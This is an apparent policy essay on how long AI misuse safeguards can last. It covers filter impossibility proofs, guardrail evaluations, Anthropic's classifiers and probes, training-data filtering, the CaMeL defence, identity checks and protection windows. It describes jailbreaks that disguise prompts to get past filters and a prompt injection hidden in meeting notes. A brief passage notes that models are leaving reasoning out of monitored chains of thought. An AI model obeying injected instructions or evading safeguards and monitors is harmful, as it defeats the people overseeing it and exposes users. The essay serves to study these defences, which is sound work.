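Ball and colleagues prove a worst-case result that models exist for which filtering fails, but they don't prove that it fails for every model. The model in their proof has a special mode for finding and unlocking hidden requests, and they concede in the first version of the paper that it behaves in a "deliberately pathological" way. Quanta Magazine's headline, that AI protections will always have holes, is therefore somewhat broader than the theorem.

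They answer that someone outside the company, such as a regulator, may have to impose a filter without seeing the model's internals. Such a filter would have to work for any model, so a single exception rules out a general guarantee. That seems right for a regulator, but it is less of a problem for a developer guarding one particular model it knows well.

The experiments give some evidence that the problem is real. Ball and colleagues sent 1,097 known jailbreak prompts to two freely available filters, and 34% got past one filter and 79% got past the other. The team then disguised the prompts in five simple ways, so that a reader had to work to understand them. More prompts got through in nine of the ten combinations of disguise and filter, and for the better filter the share rose from 34% to between 66% and 88%. Quanta Magazine reports that another group, led by Jaiden Fairoze at Berkeley,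 got disguised requests past the filters of several commercial chatbots.

But the two filters in the first experiment were small, and getting past a filter is only part of getting a useful answer. The disguises were also much easier to see through than a time-lock puzzle. A developer could probably counter them by making the filter a little stronger, which wouldn't work against a time-lock puzzle. The experiments support the general idea that attackers can exploit a gap in computing power, but they don't show that anyone can carry out the attack in the proof against a model in use.

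The main theorem doesn't cover a filter as strong as the model. Ball and colleagues reply that anyone who could build such a filter might as well use it in place of the model, and would then have to ask what makes the filter itself safe. This argument is stronger when nobody trusts the model than in cases of ordinary misuse, where a company may largely trust its model but want a second check on what users ask. Cost is the bigger obstacle to using such a filter. Companies can save money by running the expensive check only on suspicious traffic, as OpenAI does, but then a weak classifier decides what counts as suspicious.

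Filters that check the model's answers have more information to work with. Ball and colleagues prove a limit for these filters too, even when the filter is stronger than the model. However, the proof applies to cases where harm is very hard to judge from the answer, such as a long business plan that quietly disadvantages certain customers. They accept that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Harm is probably easier to recognise in instructions for making a weapon, but it may not be in a single harmless-looking step of a long hacking task.

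Finally, the theorems apply only to filters that have no access to the model's internals. OpenAI and Anthropic now use activation classifiers, which do have access, so the theorems don't show whether these classifiers work.

### Filters tuned to known attacks

Developers can train a classifier only on examples of attacks that people have already tried. If the classifier learns what those attacks look like instead of what makes them dangerous, it will do well on them but badly on new ones.

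Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on ten freely available guardrail models, including some from Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba. Each model classified 1,445 prompts as safe or unsafe. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections that the guardrails' developers could have used in training, and 145 were new. Accuracy was the share of prompts a guardrail classified as expected, so letting a harmless prompt through counted as a success.

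Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall score. It classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Every guardrail for which Young lists both figures did worse on the new prompts. One of IBM's models fell the least, from 56.2% to 49.7%, but it started from a lower score than Qwen3Guard-8B.

These figures are hard to compare because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the new ones were. A guardrail that lets nearly everything through will therefore score much better on the public set, even if it is no better at spotting attacks there. Young's totals allow a rough estimate of the scores on harmful prompts alone. By that estimate, Qwen3Guard still fell from about 90% to between 29% and 36%, so its drop is real. For Google's ShieldGemma-9B, the reported fall of 28 points shrinks to nine at most. The estimates are also approximate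 because the counts in the paper's tables don't quite add up.

The new prompts were also subtler. Most of the old, public prompts were open requests for something harmful or used well-known tricks, while many of the new ones included a plausible professional reason. One of Young's examples of a hard case is a question about what protects against social engineering (tricking people into revealing secrets), which many people would call harmless. Some of the fall may therefore come from debatable labels, or from prompts that would have been hard to classify at any time.

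Young suspects that some guardrails had seen the public prompts in training, but acknowledges that the data can't prove it. The new sample was small, with a margin of error of about eight points, and Young wrote the prompts expecting them to succeed. Young left out commercial filters because their terms of service restrict this kind of testing. Still, the top scorer fell by more than 50 points, far more than the margin of error can explain. This is good evidence that a benchmark score can hide a serious weakness, but weaker evidence that guardrails weaken over time, because Young tested each one only once.

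### A model that is harder to watch

A fixed safeguard faces changes in the model it guards as well as in attackers, and changes in the model can weaken a monitor even when no attacker is involved. AISI, the UK institute, warned in May 2026 that oversight would probably become harder. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises test results that support this warning.

A monitor that reads the chain of thought is limited mainly by what the model writes there, not by computing power. Developers typically use one leading model to monitor another, so the monitor can improve along with the model. But if a newer model leaves out more of its reasoning, retraining the monitor won't recover the missing text. The developer would have to change the model or find another source of evidence, which is harder than updating a filter that has fallen behind on recent jailbreaks.

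### Updated safeguards and ordinary attackers

The main objection is that this argument concerns safeguards that nobody updates, or worst cases that few attackers ever reach. Developers do update their filters, and Quanta Magazine observes that companies seem to patch jailbreaks as quickly as they appear. Most people who want something dangerous are not cryptographers who can work on an attack for months. Nasr and colleagues themselves think detectors are worth having, because they stop some unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks.

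People who hold the view can accept much of this. According to NIST, Vassilev advises continually searching for new attacks before real attackers find them, continually updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage when they are broken. That advice makes sense only if a safeguard loses value when nobody maintains it. On this view the work never ends, because each update leaves other gaps and the developer doesn't know where they are. Neither proof settles whether retraining can keep up in practice.

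Ball and colleagues are less willing to dismiss worst cases. They recall a flaw in programs on Ethereum, a blockchain, that had looked like a theoretical curiosity until attackers used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. The example is fair but selective. Many theoretical weaknesses presumably never lead to an attack, and nobody keeps a list of those.

A better reply is that attackers can share what they find. Vassilev points out that when hackers discover a flaw in one company's system, someone usually exploits the same flaw elsewhere soon afterwards. Finding a universal jailbreak may take an expert, but people with far less skill can then use it until the developer blocks it, so it is not very reassuring that few people could find one.

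Vassilev also thinks AI is harder to defend than ordinary software. Finding an unknown flaw in ordinary software has often taken the resources of a state. AI models take instructions in human language, which offers practically limitless ways to hide a harmful purpose. Yet Vassilev's goal is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have, not to make them impossible. If developers can achieve that, a safeguard with gaps may still stop nearly all attackers, and measuring the resources needed to break it matters more than proving that it can be broken.

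## The view that safeguards can be made to last

OpenAI and Anthropic keep building safeguards, though both accept that attackers will find gaps in any of them. They are betting that protection can last if gaps stay hard to find and the developer closes each one soon after it is found. This takes constant upkeep. A developer can also rely less on spotting attacks by leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model, restricting what an agent can do, or checking who the users are.

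### From written rules to a working classifier

Maintaining a safeguard is only practical if the developer can change it quickly. A classifier learns from many labelled examples, and collecting them by hand for each new threat would be slow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic has language models write the examples instead.

The process starts with a list of rules in ordinary English, which Anthropic calls a constitution. For chemical weapons, the rules permit topics such as high-school chemistry and common medications, and forbid topics such as acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes example requests and answers for each rule. Other programs translate and reword these examples and turn some into known kinds of jailbreak, and another model invents new attacks. The developers add ordinary harmless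 conversations and train a language model to tell permitted conversations from forbidden ones.

In the 2025 design, this produced two classifiers. One read the request, and the other read the answer as the model wrote it. After every token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system cut the answer off if the estimate passed a threshold. The developers chose the threshold by checking how many ordinary conversations the system would block.

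Testers then attack the system. If a type of attack gets through, the developers can generate examples of it and retrain. If the system blocks too many harmless questions, they can add permitted topics. For a new threat, they have to write new rules, but much of the work after that is automatic. The developers hope the classifier will learn to recognize the forbidden subject itself instead of the wording of old attacks. Young's tests suggested that public guardrails had relied on that wording.

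### Anthropic's classifiers from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack its first version, and about 183 were active. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400, and submitted 113 reports. No reported jailbreak got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. One seemed to at first, but only because a programming error let some text through after the classifier had flagged it.

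However, this prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which would have made it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. It refused 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the unguarded model and needed 23.7% more computing power to run. In automated tests, the guarded model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts unlike those in its training data, compared with 14% without classifiers.

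The testers spent thousands of hours attacking one system, but the 0.38% figure comes from a different system that they never attacked. The paper's summary gives the two figures close together. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the original rules, which covered all four kinds of weapon, the resulting system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

Further testing found two classes of attack that could bypass this design, largely because neither classifier checked the whole conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's response. The company first switched to an exchange classifier, which checks each answer together with the request that led to it. This was harder to break but cost 50% more to run. To save money, Anthropic then added a smaller classifier that screens all traffic and passes the most suspicious tenth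 to the exchange classifier. The smaller classifier never refuses anything itself, so its false alarms only add computing time. The version built for everyday use screens traffic with a probe instead, which is even cheaper to run.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Test attempts | High-risk breaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
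| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production system and found one high-risk break, which took them 30 hours. A high-risk break is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. No attack got all eight answers. If the older design still added roughly 24% to the cost of running a model, the production system would add less than 1%, but this is a rough guess because the designs differ.

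The savings are clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because there were so few breaks. At the two-stage system's rate, testers would expect 1.7 breaks in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none nearly half the time by chance. Even at the oldest design's rate, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which they are not, and Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests. Most of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% came from something other than the new architecture, because the older design refused only 0.073% when Anthropic rebuilt it for this comparison.

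People hunting for rewards are not the most dangerous attackers either. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that a well-resourced attacker could still evade the classifiers on three Claude models, including the one the production system was guarding. The evidence supports maintaining safeguards more strongly than it supports relying on any single version. In about a year, Anthropic made a known weakness much harder to exploit and cut the running cost by more than 95%, while the rate of breaks fell or at worst stayed flat.

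### Probes and larger models

The main proof in the previous section applies to filters that have no access to the model's internals. A probe uses the model's activations, the thousands of numbers the model computes while processing each token. It multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. In symbols, p = σ(w·a + b), where a is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

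The probe adds almost no computation because it reads activations the model has to compute anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

Training a probe is harder than using one, because a dangerous answer often begins harmlessly. If the developers labelled every token in it as dangerous, the probe would learn to flag harmless openings. Anthropic's method therefore gives the most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. It also averages the scores over 16 tokens in training, so that one odd word doesn't have too much influence.

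On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, Anthropic's probe did almost as well as a classifier made from a small Claude model, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two worked much better together than either did alone. Their mistakes overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers, and defence in depth depends on layers that make different mistakes.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, tested whether probes stay accurate as models grow, using 20 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They trained probes on each model and built six sets of examples in which each item has a near-identical twin with the opposite label. In one pair, one request is about printing passable banknotes at home and the other is about printing stage money. They measured a probe's error as the chance that it ranks such examples the wrong way round, so 0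 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

With plenty of labelled examples, the error E fell as the models grew, following E = A × N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters in billions. For one family of models, on the task of telling true statements from false ones, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22. Doubling the model's size therefore cut the error by about 14%, and halving the error would take a model about 23 times as large. Across the five families, the reduction in error per doubling ranged from 7% to 24%. Larger models also needed fewer labels. The smallest model in the first family needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its lowest error, while the largest needed about 240.

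A separate filter falls further behind as the model gets stronger, but a new probe on the stronger model has better information to work with, so upkeep might even get easier in this respect.

Each new model still needs a new probe, since an old one doesn't carry over. Wu and Wei's results can at least help developers plan, because formulas fitted to smaller models predicted the probes' average ranking error on the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. But they tested the probes on fixed examples, including old public jailbreak templates, and nobody was actively trying to fool them. The models also hadn't yet been trained as assistants. And average ranking error is a poor guide to how a probe will perform in a service where nearly every request is harmless and false positives have to stay very rare.

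### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer has less need to recognise jailbreaks if the model lacks the information the attacker wants. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, after removing biology texts that might help someone build a weapon.

A word list passed more than 90% of the documents because they contained too few suspicious terms. In one version, a small classifier checked some of the remaining documents and kept the harmless ones. In the strictest version, the researchers removed everything the word list caught, about 8% of the main training text. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. Word lists make poor chat filters, but they are better suited to filtering training data because the people who wrote the documents weren't trying to get past them.

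Models trained on filtered data scored about as well as guessing on one version of a test about dangerous biology, with no visible loss on tests of general knowledge. A jailbreak can't extract facts that a model never learned, but this protection depends on the filter having caught the relevant documents.

The method is most useful for open-weight models, because it keeps working after people download them. Anyone with a copy can retrain it, and a few hundred steps or fewer had consistently undone earlier protections. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this isn't much retraining in absolute terms. Theirs took about 17 hours on two chips. They think good training material would be harder for an attacker to get than computing power, and point out that the fairly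 harmless collection they used cost over $200,000 to make, including its tests.

The protection fails when the model gets the missing information from another source. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, as a search tool might. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood both retraining and supplying the information. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the information with a search tool gains little from the model. That is a fair point about simple facts, but a capable model could still help a novice apply them.

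Filtering also makes a model less useful to legitimate users, since a vaccine researcher may need the same facts as someone building a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running the model itself could connect trusted users to a database of the missing material. They also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general behaviour, because similar efforts to make models less toxic have had mixed results. Filtering would probably do less to prevent hacking, which relies heavily on ordinary programming skill.

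Data exclusion could become less effective as models improve, because a much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the science that remains in its training data. These experiments can't test that possibility.

### Limiting what an agent can do

An agent can cause harm even when its user is honest. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads it during an ordinary task might obey. Most defences try to spot or resist the hidden instruction. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, aims to make it harmless even if nobody spots it.

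Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague, but the notes contain a hidden instruction to send everything to a stranger. CaMeL divides the work between two models. The planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to the colleague. The other model reads the notes and writes the summary, but it has no tools, so it can't send anything. Conventional software then carries out the plan. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal for extending the design, this software labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against written rules and allows or denies the action.

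The hidden instruction can still distort the summary, but it can't add a step to the plan. This holds however cleverly the attacker words the instruction, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as attackers improve.

Estimates differ on how much CaMeL reduces the share of tasks completed. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the injection attacks in a common set of tests while completing a comparable share of the tasks. But in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found a much larger reduction, averaging 21.6 percentage points, on a set of professional tasks that involve several agents. The reduction was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so it may shrink as models improve.

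The design fits less well when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the planner must write the whole plan without seeing the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote instructions in advance for every situation it could foresee. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five in the simpler tests, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could also still use a misleading screen to steer an agent into the wrong branch of a plan. The attacker can't add actions, but taking a planned action in the wrong situation may do enough harm.

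The guarantee also failed when Peters-Gill and colleagues connected several agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. One agent could include text from an untrusted source in its instructions to another, which then treated the text as a request from its user. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent had separate protection. None succeeded once the researchers also kept instructions and outside data separate between agents, but this lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points on the professional tasks. The attacks may have been too weak to test newer models, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without protection. Still, a guarantee that was sound for one agent stopped applying when the system around it changed, much as the Westwall's bunkers stopped fitting the army's guns.

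CaMeL also assumes that the user is honest. The planner follows the user's request, so the design does nothing to stop a user who directly asks for an attack.

### Checking who is asking

A security engineer and a criminal may ask a model the same question about a flaw, and no filter can tell them apart by the words alone. OpenAI addresses this with a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted defenders more capable help than ordinary users get. In *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI sets out the principle that access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards.

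The programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* says OpenAI later added further levels of access for people willing to do more to prove that they are defenders. Individual members must show a government ID. Since 1 September they have also needed a passkey stored on a physical device to log in, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anyone without such a passkey goes back to standard access. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI is also tightening restrictions on high-risk organisations and countries.

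These checks can't establish what a person intends to do, but they make misuse riskier, because the company knows whom to ban or report, and a banned user can't regain trusted access just by opening a new account. They also let the company keep the tools available to defenders while strictly limiting everyone else.

A thief could take over a member's account, which is presumably why OpenAI now requires the passkey. An employee of a trusted company could also misuse its legitimate access. The checks will also exclude some harmless users, such as a student without the right documents or an independent researcher in a restricted country. The programme changed at least twice in its first seven months, so identity checks need upkeep as well.

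### Can defenders catch up by spending more?

AI developers and attackers are both likely to put more effort into this contest, and it isn't obvious which side will gain. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that growing investment on both sides can favour the attacker at first and the defender later.

Suppose a piece of software has ten unknown flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them separately, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If each finds two at random, each of the attacker's two has an 80% chance of still being open, so the attacker can expect 1.6 usable flaws. That number rises to 2.5 if both find five, then falls to 1.6 if both find eight and to zero if both find all ten. In general, if there are N flaws and the attacker finds A while the defender finds D, the attacker can expect A × (N − D)/N usable flaws.

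Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that are together enough to produce this pattern. An attack on a fully defended point must fail. The defender must be able to defend every point fully with enough spending. At some lower level of spending, the defense must have gaps the attacker can exploit. The attack as a whole must achieve something if it succeeds at any point, and nothing if it fails at all of them.

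Garfinkel and Dafoe use the example of the Maginot Line, which France built along part of its eastern border before the Second World War. Germany attacked through Belgium, where the line did not reach. France had not extended it, partly because of the cost. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have closed the gap. For missile attacks on a ship, however, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growth on both sides to keep helping the attacker, because interceptors would get in one another's way long before they formed a complete screen.

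Complete coverage may be just as hard for chat filters, because there are endless ways to phrase a request. The impossibility results suggest that, for some models, gaps will always remain. The calculation also assumes that no new flaws appear during the search, but every new AI model may introduce some.

A developer can close many gaps with one fix if most jailbreaks are variants of a few ideas. Garfinkel and Dafoe also show that defenders do better when both sides tend to find the same flaws, which may well happen if both search with similar AI models. But the argument doesn't show how much spending it would take before defenders start to gain, or whether filters are anywhere near that point.

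Permission limits look more promising by this standard. An agent has a limited number of tools, and software can check every use of them. The remaining gaps are then mostly in the rules, which people can read and correct.

### The cost of never finishing

Critics can fairly call upkeep an endless expense, but companies keep fixing flaws in ordinary software even though they know more will turn up. Upkeep makes sense if a year of protection is worth a year's cost, and parts of that cost are falling. Anthropic's production classifier uses less than 4% of the computing power that the older design needed. The rewards in the 2025 testing programme came to $95,000, a small sum for a company of Anthropic's size. If Wu and Wei's results hold for larger models, developers may also need fewer labels for each new probe.

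These figures leave out probably the larger costs, such as staff and the computing needed to create training data and search for new jailbreaks. A developer also has to maintain the safeguards on every model it still offers and work fast when a safeguard breaks, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026.

The objection is hardest to answer for developers who can't keep updating their safeguards. A company that runs out of money or loses interest stops updating them, and the developer of an open-weight model can't update copies that people have already downloaded. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data makes more sense for these developers because they only have to do it once, before release. A company that runs its own model can do this and also maintain a classifier. If an attacker then gets past the classifier, the model still won't have learned some of the most dangerous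 facts.

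## The view that a safeguard only has to buy time

Even a safeguard that nobody breaks loses its value once attackers can download an equally capable model without one. Some people who accept this argue that a safeguard that will eventually fail is still worth building if it prevents harm until then and defenders use the delay to prepare. The Westwall's designers reasoned similarly when they planned it to slow an attack until reserves arrived.

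Preparation matters because delay alone may only postpone the harm. A criminal who can't get a model's help with an attack in April may carry it out in October, when a free model can help. If the target has repaired its software by then, the attack fails.

A safeguard can delay attackers only until the protection window closes, when the capability it guards becomes freely available elsewhere. If someone finds a universal jailbreak two months into a six-month window and the developer can't patch it, attackers get the capability four months early.

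### How capabilities spread

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of developers learning to get more out of the same computing power. More developers can afford a model of a given ability (the access effect), and every developer gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect). In a hypothetical case with three developers on different budgets, the richest reaches a dangerous capability first. The second reaches it after further gains in efficiency, but by then the richest has a much better model. The poorest has to wait even longer.

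Suppose a capability initially costs $1 billion to train, and the cost falls by a factor of three each year. A developer with $100 million can afford it after about two years, and one with $10 million after about four. In general, if the initial cost is C, the budget is B and the cost falls by a factor of f each year, the wait is ln(C/B)/ln(f) years.

Real windows are much shorter, because attackers don't need to train anything. Once a well-funded developer publishes a model's parameters, everyone else can have the capability for the cost of running it. One such developer is Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM series of open-weight models. It was worth about $65 billion in July 2026, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The length of the window therefore depends mainly on how quickly a few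 such companies catch up and whether they publish their models' parameters.

Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that trying to hold the window open forever would be a mistake. A government can follow the most advanced models by watching a small number of huge computing centres, but to stop novices from making a known pathogen, it has to restrict a fixed level of ability, which gets cheaper every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective.

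Toner proposes treating the gap between the leading models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private at first. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps novices with biology. Because the buffer starts with a clear forecast, it can be longer than the protection window.

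Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe the preparation as a three-step cycle in which people identify and assess a risk, look for possible responses, and then carry out the best ones and measure whether they worked. They call a society resilient if it has a strong capacity to keep doing this. How useful a delay is depends on how long the particular defence takes, so six months may be plenty for a defence that takes six weeks and almost useless for one that takes six years.

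### How long the window is now

Researchers estimate the window by measuring how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose parameters stay private. Most recent estimates of the overall lag are between four and eight months. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months.

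CAISI's figures are higher. In an April 2026 test, it put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind US frontier models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as a closed model released six months earlier.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. The lag is four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, according to *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four months on a general index and up to eight on a set of longer tasks. The institute suggests that trailing developers may tune their models more heavily to well-known tests, or that open models may struggle more with long tasks. If either is true, the higher figures are probably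 the better guide to what an attacker could do with an open model in practice.

The same test results only partly support the common belief that open models are steadily catching up. The overall gap narrowed for a year and a half up to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Since then, the trend has depended on which tests researchers use.

The evidence on hacking is better. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open models four to seven months behind the frontier in July 2026, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker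 evidence because it had fewer simulations than short tasks. In October, Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. It used a different method, so this doesn't show that the gap has grown since July.

A model's average lag can understate what it does in its best attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by the British and American institutes of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its planned open-weight release in July. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to do that only in April. An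 attacker who can try ten times may care more about the best attempt than the average.

Repeated attempts are also cheap. AISI estimates that a long run of this kind cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, versus $85 with the older closed models in its comparison. But the simulated network had no active defenders, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

New windows also open before earlier ones have closed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models could get through the institute's hardest simulated network, which has stronger security and no planted way in. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Defenders who have just prepared for what models could do in April already have to think about what they can do in December.

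There seems to be no comparable estimate for biology, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other fields. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% on difficult problems in physics, chemistry and biology, while three leading closed models scored 79% to 83%. The gap was wider on a test of writing attacks on software flaws, where GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and the closed models scored 38.1% to 57.2%. The lag in scientific knowledge may therefore be shorter than the lag in hacking, although solving exam problems is a poor substitute for laboratory work.

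GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct. For some kinds of help, the time a safeguard can buy may already have run out. AISI found that in early 2024 the best models passed its baseline for biologists with doctorates, and any lag of the usual length would have ended long ago.

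### Project Glasswing

The clearest attempt to use a protection window began in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public as a safeguard and gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing and committed $100 million in free usage. It expected many companies to have similar models soon, and thought that nobody, itself included, yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

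Repairing a software flaw takes several steps after it is found. Security researchers first reproduce the problem and judge how serious it is. They then report it to the people who maintain the software, who have to write and release a repair, called a patch. Users remain exposed to the flaw until they install the patch.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a report on the project's first weeks, shows how much work each step takes. About 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own and other important software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

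Open-source software was much slower to repair. Mythos Preview flagged an estimated 6,202 serious flaws in more than 1,000 projects. Outside firms, and occasionally Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as serious. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Many are volunteers who were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written reports. Companies that used a less capable Claude model on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of this difference to companies being able to fix their own code without going through volunteers and a disclosure process. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a plan to shift support from finding flaws to fixing them and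 getting the patches to users.

Schneier, a security expert, denies in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws than other models. He also objects that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to check its data. Anthropic withheld them because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, which is sensible but leaves outsiders with little evidence.

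The criticism grew sharper in November. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic's records marked only 217 as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. About 1,654 findings were duplicates. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

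These figures understate what the project achieved. A summary of Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives 217 as the number of flaws the whole project got fixed, but Mozilla alone had fixed more than that by May. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that, at the end of November, Anthropic counted 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws in open-source projects, plus more than 18,000 issues fixed in its internal systems. By that count, about 12% of the open-source flaws had been patched, compared with 0.6% on VulnCheck's figures. The two counts probably include different kinds of findings.

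Even at 12%, most of the known flaws had no confirmed patch after more than seven months, which is about as long as the protection window in hacking. But the number of patches is a crude measure of safety, because a patch for a popular browser protects far more people than one for an obscure program. Anthropic had chosen to start with partners whose software many others depend on. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could attribute to Anthropic. This may be because the repairs came in time, or because attackers would never have used most of these flaws anyway.

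A slow repair can also create a new danger. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that an open-weight model could exploit browser fixes that developers had published but not yet shipped to users. Defenders therefore need to write patches and get them onto people's computers before attackers can exploit them.

### Biology needs more time

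Defenders have a big advantage in software because a company can write a patch once and send it to millions of computers overnight, whereas nobody can update people's immune systems that way.

The first Covid-19 vaccines were exceptionally quick, but still took most of a year to go from the publication of the virus's genome to approval for general use, and much longer to reach most of the world. Scientists have been working on a universal flu vaccine for decades. Toner lists such a vaccine among the projects that could make society more resilient, along with factories that can scale up production quickly, better systems for detecting outbreaks, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Some of these need new laws or international agreement as well as research. Governments could probably stockpile masks during a lag of four to eight months, but most of the other projects would take much longer.

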